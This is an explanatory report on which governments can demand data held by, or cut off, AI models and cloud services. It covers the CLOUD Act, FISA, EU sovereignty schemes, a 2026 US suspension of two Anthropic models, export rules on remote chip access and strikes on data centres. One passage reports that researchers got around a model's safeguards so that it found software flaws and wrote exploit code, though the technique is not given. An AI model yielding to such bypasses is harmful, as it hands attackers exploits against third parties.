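A government may have a legal claim to data held abroad without being able to enforce it. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. An international court ruled in 1927 that international law did not forbid the prosecution. Latombe (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a working paper for the French National Assembly, cites the case to show that laws with effect abroad are nothing new. But the court also ruled that a state may not use its powers on another state's territory without permission.

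An American court can therefore order Microsoft to hand over a file stored in Stockholm, but FBI agents can't go there and seize it. The order works because Microsoft's head office and much of its property are within the court's reach, and because an employee in the United States can copy the file over the same kind of fast network that lets a hospital use a distant data centre. Richardson and colleagues note that whether a government's claim to data gives it real control depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and any international agreements.

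### The emails in Dublin

Microsoft's dispute with the Justice Department was about where a search takes place when a company copies a file from one country to another. In December 2013 a New York judge issued a warrant for an email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which it stored in Dublin.

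Both sides agreed that American police could not carry out a search in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the search would happen there, so investigators should ask the Irish authorities for help under a treaty. The government argued that Microsoft would disclose the emails in the United States, where an employee could retrieve them remotely.

A trial court ruled for the government in 2014. An appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016, because nothing in the 1986 law behind the warrant showed that Congress meant it to apply abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and the Court dismissed the case in April because the two sides had nothing left to dispute.

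### What a CLOUD Act order requires

The CLOUD Act extended the reach of the 1986 law but kept its conditions. Investigators normally need a warrant to get the contents of a message or file, and a judge must first find probable cause to believe that the contents include evidence of a crime. Investigators can get account details more easily. The law covers companies that carry messages, or that store or process data for the public, and this probably includes companies that sell access to a model.

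The duty to hand over data stored abroad can also cover data held by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and by foreign companies with American customers, according to *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report to the French Senate (Richard, 2025).

An order could cover a stored copy of the hospital's conversation with the model, but not a prompt the provider has already deleted. However, investigators can require the provider to preserve what it has while they apply for a warrant.

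The CLOUD Act gives providers 14 days to contest an order through a special procedure. They can use it only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and disclosure risks breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. A judge can then cancel or change the order if disclosure would actually break that law and the interests of justice favour doing so. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The EU opened talks in 2019 but had no agreement by 2025, so French customers lacked this protection.

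A provider can also appeal to comity, the long-standing principle that courts should respect other countries' laws. A judge weighs how important the data is to the investigation, whether investigators could get it another way, and how much disclosure would harm the other country's interests. American courts have often ordered disclosure despite foreign laws against it. They can also forbid the provider to tell the customer about the order, which keeps the customer from contesting it.

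### When the provider holds no key

The Act doesn't require a provider to decrypt data if it doesn't have the key. If only the hospital holds the key to its stored records, American investigators would have to approach the hospital, most likely by asking France for help, and French judges would decide on the request.

The head of Microsoft France told a sworn hearing in May 2026 that the company cannot supply readable data when the customer keeps the encryption keys in its own vault (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). According to Richard, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, thinks encryption doesn't protect customers adequately from foreign laws, partly because they usually keep their keys in the cloud too. Customer-held keys also don't protect new prompts, which the provider's software can read.

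It is unclear whether an American court could order a provider to change its software to capture future prompts. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. It dropped the request after getting into the phone another way, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies work under looser laws. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States, and requires providers to help them in secret. The agencies don't have to suspect a crime or get a warrant for each person. A special court approves the categories of information and the procedures, usually once a year, and the agencies choose the targets.

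In 2024 Congress extended the law to many other companies with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. A company that houses servers for others may now have to help, even if it has no dealings with the people who use those servers. A company can contest a demand before the special court, and Microsoft told the French deputies that it had won a case against a FISA order.

Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, covers intelligence that American agencies collect abroad by their own means, for instance by tapping cables. According to Latombe, it allows mass collection without a judge or any right of appeal. American agencies generally have to use FISA to get a foreigner's data from a server in Virginia, but if the server is in Stockholm, they can also try to collect the data under the executive order. Moving data out of the United States can therefore remove a legal barrier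 for American agencies. Encrypting data in transit gives some protection, as the European Data Protection Board accepted, because the order doesn't compel any company to hand over keys.

### Microsoft before the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the senators were asking about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public bodies.

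Pixel Envy's *French Data Under U.S. Firms Is Not Protected From U.S. Government Access* repeats a passage from the inquiry's report that was quoted in the press. The senators asked Carniaux to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. He replied, "No, I can't guarantee that."

Microsoft's witnesses added that no European company or public body had been affected, according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that they also said Microsoft had kept European customers' data in the EU since January 2025. But where data is stored makes no difference to a CLOUD Act order.

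Microsoft gave slightly different figures in May 2026. The head of Microsoft France told the National Assembly's inquiry that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, and had disclosed a private company's data once in three years. Either that case came after the Senate hearing, or Microsoft left it out of its earlier answer.

The deputies asked the American cloud companies several times whether they would hand over French data if they lost every appeal. Microsoft said it contests orders and offered to answer in writing. Amazon said the situation had never arisen, because it had never given the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Google said it complies with judges' orders in every country where it operates.

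Outsiders can't easily check these figures. Amazon said its count includes secret demands, but Google said American law allows it to publish only broad ranges for FISA demands, such as 0 to 500. The inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, asked how a company could publish exact figures if some demands were secret.

Richard also cites figures from France's Court of Auditors showing that American federal agencies sought data from nearly 120,000 Google accounts in the second half of 2023, up from fewer than 5,000 before 2010. The figures don't show how many of these accounts were European or how many belonged to public bodies. Disclosures of French government data seem to be rare or non-existent, but a government planning for a serious dispute with the United States cares more about what American law allows than about how often agencies have used it.

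France also uses its own power over American companies. Google receives about 15,000 French requests a year and answers 80% of them. The EU has adopted much the same rule as the CLOUD Act for criminal cases. A 2023 regulation, due to apply from August 2026, lets a judge in one member state order a cloud provider to produce evidence regardless of where the data is.

### China and the host country

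China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services and to keep the services' secrets. Richard cites an earlier Senate inquiry into TikTok that raised concerns that the law could lead Chinese companies to hand over foreigners' data.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or security services need data for an investigation. It also forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. The law does not set out a way for a company to contest an intelligence request before an independent judge. A customer of a Chinese cloud company therefore has less legal protection than a customer of an American one, even if the two companies' machines are in the same city.

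The host country has the most direct powers. Its police can search the building, seize servers and question staff, and many countries can compel people to hand over encryption keys. In Britain, someone who refuses can face two years in prison, or five in a national security case. A developer that keeps its keys abroad should therefore keep the people who control them abroad too.

A host government could also order or persuade people on site to help it attack secure enclaves. TEE.fail demonstrated this kind of attack, which requires physical access to the server. Going straight to the machines would let the host government bypass the provider's lawyers, while the provider's home government can make its demand quietly at head office.

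The host can also collect data from cables. Sweden requires companies that own cables crossing its border to give its signals intelligence agency access to the traffic. The hospital's prompts cross that border on their way from Paris to Stockholm, though they are encrypted at that point.

### Who runs the world's data centres

The home country's claim matters more if foreign companies run many of the data centres. In mid-2024, Richardson and colleagues used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for data-centre projects in 193 countries, then checked the sources by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data centre or sold cloud services from it. They used the money invested as a rough measure of computing power because few projects disclosed how many chips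 they had.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, other than Chinese | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value, because they run many of the largest. Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment. That figure combines all American and Chinese operators, although most of the Chinese investment is in China. Without the Chinese investment in China, the foreign share is about 49%.

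The unknown operators make a much bigger difference. The American share is 75% among projects with a known operator, but across all projects it could be anywhere from 48% to 84%, depending on how many of the unknown operators are American. The search could also have favoured American companies, since its standard question asked about partnerships with large companies, which get more publicity than small domestic data centres. Chinese projects are probably missing because little about them is public.

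Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over 76% of the world's computing power. They reach this figure by adding the 54% they place on American soil to 48% of the remainder. But the 54% comes from a survey of hyperscale data centres, very large sites that a few mostly American companies dominate, so it may not apply to computing power in general. The data also ends in the third quarter of 2024, so it leaves out the two years of rapid construction that followed.

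The study better supports the simpler point that a government cannot fully escape American orders by building a data centre at home if it hires an American company to run it. Building at home removes the American claim based on territory, but not the claim based on jurisdiction over the company.

### What the remedies change

Governments and companies have tried several ways to limit foreign demands.

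| Remedy | Where the data is | Who owns the provider | Who can still demand the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US transfer agreement | May move to the United States | No change | The United States |
| Data residency in Europe | Europe | No change | The host country, and the United States through the provider |
| European subsidiary of an American company | Europe | Still American, with European staff | The host country, and the United States through the parent |
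| European-owned provider | Europe | European | The host country, and countries where the provider does business |
| Data embassy | Abroad, under the user country's law | Depends on who runs it | The operator's home country |

### Making transfers lawful

European privacy law allows companies to send personal data to a country freely if the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. The Commission has approved three arrangements for the United States, and the EU's Court of Justice has struck down two. Both cases began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, about Facebook sending Europeans' data to America. In the 2020 judgment, Schrems II, the Court found that American law let intelligence agencies collect more data than was proportionate and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge this in court.

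The third arrangement is the Data Privacy Framework of July 2023. To support it, the United States created a court to review Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Latombe, the deputy who chaired the May 2026 hearing, challenged the framework, but the EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025, and he appealed the following month. His working paper describes the framework as still in force. The paper must date from February 2026, despite its printed year.

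The General Court assessed American law as it stood in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the board that oversees how American agencies protect privacy, leaving it without a quorum. A later challenge to the framework based on newer facts could therefore succeed despite the Court's ruling.

The framework makes transfers lawful but doesn't prevent American agencies from demanding data. European law offers some protection. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign order for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data, which probably includes most model weights, if that access would conflict with European law.

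These rules can't cancel an American order, so an American provider subject to both has to choose which country's law to break. Its choice will depend partly on which country can impose the larger penalty.

### Choosing a European owner

A customer can avoid orders to an American provider by choosing one that no American company controls. ANSSI certifies such providers under a scheme called SecNumCloud. The provider must have its head office in the EU, and non-European shareholders may own no more than 24% of it individually or 39% together. Most of its administration and maintenance must take place in Europe. Richard reports that certified services cost 25–40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones. That premium is far higher than the 10% that Anthropic and Mistral charge for choosing a region, though part of it pays for stricter security.

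French law requires state bodies to protect their most sensitive data from foreign governments, but they have been slow to comply. The Sénat's *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route* criticised the health ministry for hosting the national health data platform with Microsoft. That arrangement began in 2019 and was supposed to last two years, but it was still in place in July 2025. To exclude American bidders, France has to show that particular data needs the protection, because it is bound by a World Trade Organization agreement on equal treatment in public procurement.

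The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create a common system for public bodies. According to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, its four levels would require the following:

1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider can demonstrate independence from countries outside the EU.
3. The provider meets European standards for ownership, control and staff.
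4. The provider has full control over its supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU.

An American company could meet level 1 with a data centre in Frankfurt and still have to obey the CLOUD Act. Governments would have to assess the risks to critical public services when choosing a level, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) notes that the Commission could later extend this duty.

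The European Commission published its proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) confirms that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to it. It was still a proposal in August, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026).

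An earlier attempt at such rules failed. In 2023 France got ownership requirements into a draft EU security certificate for cloud services, with German and Italian support. Richard says Germany backed away after Amazon announced a €7.8 billion "sovereign" cloud there, and the requirements disappeared from the drafts in 2024.

Foreign governments can still demand data from a European company if it does business outside Europe. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for data that the French company OVHcloud held in France, Britain and Australia. An Ontario court upheld the order in September 2025, relying on the company's presence in Canada.

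### European subsidiaries and licensed technology

Amazon launched its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. The company told the French deputies that this cloud is separate from its others and that only European staff run it. In an ordinary cloud region, an alert about a fault in Frankfurt might go to an engineer in Seattle or Hyderabad, according to an analyst in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026).

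Amazon still owns the European company. Latombe says the CLOUD Act covers American companies and all those they control. Under the Act's wording, an American judge would probably ask whether Amazon has the right or the practical ability to get the data. If the European managers refused to cooperate and Amazon had no technical access, it could argue that it was unable to comply. The judge might not accept this argument, because Amazon owns the subsidiary and supplies its software. According to Anthony, a buyer's guide that graded seven large cloud companies found that none had an answer to the CLOUD Act.

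Two French ventures run American cloud software under French control. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software. The defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's, and Google has only a non-voting observer's seat. S3NS obtained SecNumCloud certification in December 2025. An order to Google or Microsoft to hand over customers' data would have little effect if the company really has no access to it. Although the ventures' own staff operate the software, they still depend on American technology that could contain a hidden weakness.

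### Data embassies

A data embassy works in the opposite way, because the host country gives up its own power to demand the data. In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of essential government records there, so that the state could keep functioning if an enemy occupied Estonia or destroyed its computers. Estonia has its own servers in a Luxembourg state data centre. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the space that holds them without Estonia's consent, and they may not search or seize the equipment or data. The agreement borrows these protections from the rules for embassies, which wouldn't automatically cover a rented server room.

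Saudi Arabia proposed something similar for AI in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for comment in April 2025. A foreign government could run a "private hub" for its own use, under its own law. A company could run a data centre under a foreign state's law as an "extended hub". In a "virtual hub", a local provider would serve foreign customers, and the law of a chosen foreign state would apply to their data.

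A data embassy's security depends on the host government keeping its promise. A treaty, such as Estonia's with Luxembourg, binds the host under international law, whereas a government can repeal an ordinary statute. In either case, the host's police could enter the building if their government broke the promise.

The waiver also doesn't bind other governments. Estonia owns and controls its machines in Luxembourg, so no other government can claim the data through a foreign cloud company. If France instead hired an American company to run a hub in Riyadh, the United States would still have a claim to the data even though Saudi Arabia had waived its own.

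## Which governments can cut off the service

Estonia put copies of its records in Luxembourg mainly so that it could keep using them in a crisis. Encryption doesn't guarantee that access, because someone can still switch off the machines. It can even make a service easier to stop, since an encrypted AI model also won't load if the keyholder refuses to provide the key.

### Six ways to stop a model

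The French hospital gets an answer only if the model's owner allows it, the operator runs the machines, the software and chips work, the network carries the data, and the local grid supplies power. A government that controls any of these can stop the service. In the table, a closed model is one whose owner keeps the weights to itself.

| What someone can withhold | Whose government can order it | How soon the user notices | Does a data centre at home help? |
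|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The owner's home country | Within hours | Not if the model is closed |
| The operator's service | The operator's home country, and the host country | Within hours | Only if a domestic company runs it |
| Software updates and licences | The software maker's home country | After months, or at once if the software checks its licence online | No |
| New chips and repairs | The United States, and countries that make the chips or their parts | After months or years | No |
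| The network connection | Any country on the route | At once | Yes |
| Electricity | The host country | When the backup generators run out of fuel | Yes |

Building at home therefore protects a country reliably only against foreign interference with its network and electricity.

A slow cut-off is less dangerous than a fast one because it leaves time to find a substitute. Bleu and S3NS, the French ventures that run Microsoft's and Google's cloud software, could probably keep running their current versions if the updates stopped, but newly discovered security flaws would go unfixed. A data centre that can't buy new chips can still use its old ones. If 5% of them failed each year and nobody could repair or replace them, 77% would still work after five years, though they would be far slower than new ones.

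The US government also claims some authority over repairs. In May 2026 it told data centres that had received advanced chips without a valid licence that they could keep using and servicing them "until further notice", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

### Two disputes over email

Governments cut off ordinary cloud services abroad before they cut off AI models. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions forbid American companies to provide Khan with services. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

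Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. In both versions, Khan lost his Microsoft account, but they differ on Microsoft's role. The company's statement does not make clear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him. Either way, an official in the Netherlands lost his email because of American sanctions, and moving the servers would not have prevented it. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

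EU sanctions led Microsoft, an American company, to suspend the email and Teams accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. The EU sanctioned Nayara, which is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended the accounts four days later. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft said it was discussing with the EU how to keep the service going, and it restored access at the end of the month, before the court had ruled.

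Microsoft had a reason to comply with EU sanctions even though its head office is near Seattle, because they bind companies and staff in the EU, where it has large subsidiaries. A customer assessing who can cut off its service should therefore ask which countries could penalise its supplier. These may include countries other than the supplier's home country and the country hosting the data centre.

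### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government applied export controls to a leading AI model. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has strong safeguards that make it suitable for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

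At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

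The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. It found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, could write the same code.

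One official told Politico that the export controls on Anthropic were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its technology as dangerous. A security researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* said that if a company calls its product a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

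American users got access back first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Bove reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed blocked while Anthropic trained a new filter, which stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to its international partners.

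The government could also limit access without issuing an order. Wingrove and Metz report that, in the same weeks, OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

### How allies reacted

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the order. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models from these companies if "you can just flip the switch" overnight. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and a guest at the summit, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models.

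Politicians outside government went further. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, said that a country that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Bracy reports that Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British companies had been testing Fable 5 and hospitals had been piloting it. The model had been on sale for three days, so few hospitals can have depended on it. But a government could issue the same order against a model that hospitals had used for years.

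According to DW, Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute, a German economic research body, estimated that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China, and called for more data centres, chip factories and power supply in Europe. The European Commission had proposed similar plans before the order, so the events of June gave its officials a new argument for them.

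### If the machines had been in France

More data centres in Europe would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the order restricted access by the user's nationality, not by the location of the chips. It barred a French engineer in San Francisco but not an American doctor in Paris.

If Fable 5 had been running in Marseille at a site run by Anthropic or an American cloud company, the order would have stopped it there as it did everywhere else. Anthropic had to re-enable the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds after the controls ended, so a hospital using one of these clouds to keep its prompts in Europe would have lost the model too.

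A French operator would have had slightly more freedom to keep the service running. The weights would have been in its building, and servers that had already loaded them could have kept answering requests until the next restart, unless Anthropic's software needed regular permission to run. The French government could then have told the operator to continue. But the operator would have broken its contract with Anthropic and probably American export law, and it could have expected no new versions of the model and no more American chips.

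A secure enclave would have made even this difficult, because the key service could withhold the key after a restart. An enclave that protects a developer's weights from the host country also prevents the host from keeping the model running against the developer's wishes. So a closed American model on French soil gives France an option it wouldn't have if the machines were in Virginia, but the option would be worth using only in a very serious rupture.

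The answer is different for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. A French company with a copy on its own machines in Marseille would need nobody's permission to use it. The American government could stop an American developer from publishing the next version, or order American cloud companies to stop serving French customers, but the copy in Marseille would keep working. Where the machines are and who runs them therefore matter a great deal for an open model, whereas location hardly affects whether the owner's government can cut off a closed one. Few countries are well placed to run open models independently, because American companies run so many of the largest data centres.

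The next suspension could also be more precise than the one in June, when American companies lost access too and cybersecurity executives wrote to the government asking it to relent. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. If AI companies could tell which users were foreign, the government could cut off only those users, and it would face much less pressure at home to restore their access.

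### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 applies export controls to the remote use of chips. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies for years, but those companies could still rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The Commerce Department had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

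The new rule narrows that exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to align protections on remote access with those on physical shipment. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

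The threshold for needing a licence is 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, added up over all the chips. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A Malaysian company could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese laboratory without a licence. If it added 100 more at a site in Thailand and linked the two sites, it would need a licence, because the rule counts linked data centres as a single site, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A laboratory that trains frontier models needs many times more chips than it could rent without a licence.

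The rule also covers later changes of customer. An operator that buys chips for Malaysian banks and then rents them to a Chinese laboratory needs a licence for the change of use, even if another company imported the chips. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The agency decides on applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It also exempts the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

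The United States also puts pressure on host countries. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need American licences whoever the customer is, unless they are for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The American government may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

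In the example, a Malaysian company operates a data centre in Malaysia for a Chinese user, but it needs permission from Washington because American technology went into the chips. The United States can end such an arrangement by refusing to supply the next chips, even if the companies that own the model and run the machines are both outside American jurisdiction.

The rule's legal and practical limits are not yet clear. Morrison Foerster says some of the government's claims about older remote-access deals are contestable, and companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Remote access is also harder to police than chip smuggling. A timing check can confirm that a chip is in Johor, but not whether its user is in Beijing. The rule relies on data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

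### Moonshot's foreign chips

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, shows how useful foreign machines can be until a government intervenes. In July 2026, days after its Kimi K3 model impressed Silicon Valley, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation (Stan, *White House*, 2026). If Kratsios was right, Moonshot built one of the world's best open-weight models partly on machines in another country, with no obvious harm from the distance.

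In early November, Moonshot was reportedly still seeking Nvidia chips abroad, from European "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips. American law did not restrict this at the time, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). Within days of the new rule's announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

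The company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its next flagship model in November. The new rule could delay the model until 2027, though it was already behind schedule because of American companies' efforts to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers.

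Chips inside China would have been safer from this rule, since no foreign operator could have cut off access to them. But Moonshot rented abroad because American controls had made the best chips so hard to get in China. Its realistic alternative was fewer or slower chips, so renting was probably still the right choice, as long as it didn't plan on the access being permanent.

The hosts lost business too. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November.

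### An open-weight model as a fallback

A country that fears a suspension could keep an open-weight model ready on machines within its borders. How much quality it would lose by switching depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed models. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, an American model from Amazon, was 177 days behind.

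Other measures put the gap somewhat higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. At that lag, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones could. Mozilla thought either kind of model was good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A country that had just lost access in a political crisis might need cybersecurity most, so it shouldn't rely on the general figure.

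Benchmarks can also be a poor guide to practical use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging every generation of models by one set of tests, because each test reflects what its makers cared about at the time. It still concludes that Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 can do much of the programming and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

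Using a model three to six months behind the best ones would be tolerable for most purposes. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, its customers went back to Opus 4.8, and hospitals stayed open. Customers had that option because the US order covered only two models. If it had covered every closed American model, the best substitute for many users would have been an open-weight model, which would have set them back months rather than years.

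The best open-weight models are Chinese, but a European country that switched to one from a foreign AI service would be less dependent on its supplier, because China can't recall a downloaded copy. China could stop its companies from publishing new models, and the copy would then slowly fall behind. Users also can't rebuild these models or fully check how their developers trained them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none came with enough information about its training data to meet the standard definition of open source.

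American policy affects this fallback too, because the November rule slows the Chinese companies that supply it, which could leave France with an older model. Suppose a new Moonshot model is three months behind the closed models when it comes out, and closed models keep improving steadily. With a major release every six months, Moonshot's newest model would be between three and nine months behind, or six on average. With a release once a year, it would be between three and fifteen months behind, or nine on average. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts Chinese models up to nine months behind.

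The fallback also needs chips that a foreign company can't switch off. Z.AI's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, and at one byte per parameter, a single copy of a model that size needs at least ten H100s. A large hospital could buy that many for its own use. A country that wanted to replace most of its people's use of American models would need many thousands on the day of the suspension, when everyone else who had lost access would be trying to rent the same machines. The country could pay for chips that sit idle until then, or sign contracts that let hospitals and ministries displace other customers in an emergency. The hospital would also have to test the open model on its own work beforehand, because prompts and software written for Claude may not work as well with Kimi.

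## Attack, seizure and cable cuts

An enemy can bomb a fallback system that runs on a country's own chips, even though no foreign supplier can switch it off. In March 2026, Iranian drones disabled Amazon's data centres in two Gulf countries. In 2022, Ukraine protected its government's data from a similar threat by moving it abroad.

### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, first said that "objects" had hit one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates at about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, creating "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters shut off the power, including the generators. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck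 two of its Emirati sites, and that another drone had damaged a site in Bahrain when it came down nearby. This may have been the first physical attack on a data centre belonging to one of the biggest cloud companies, according to The Stack.

About 60 AWS services failed in the region. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists rented servers, file storage and databases among them. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank reported significant outages, and the taxi and food delivery app Careem stopped working.

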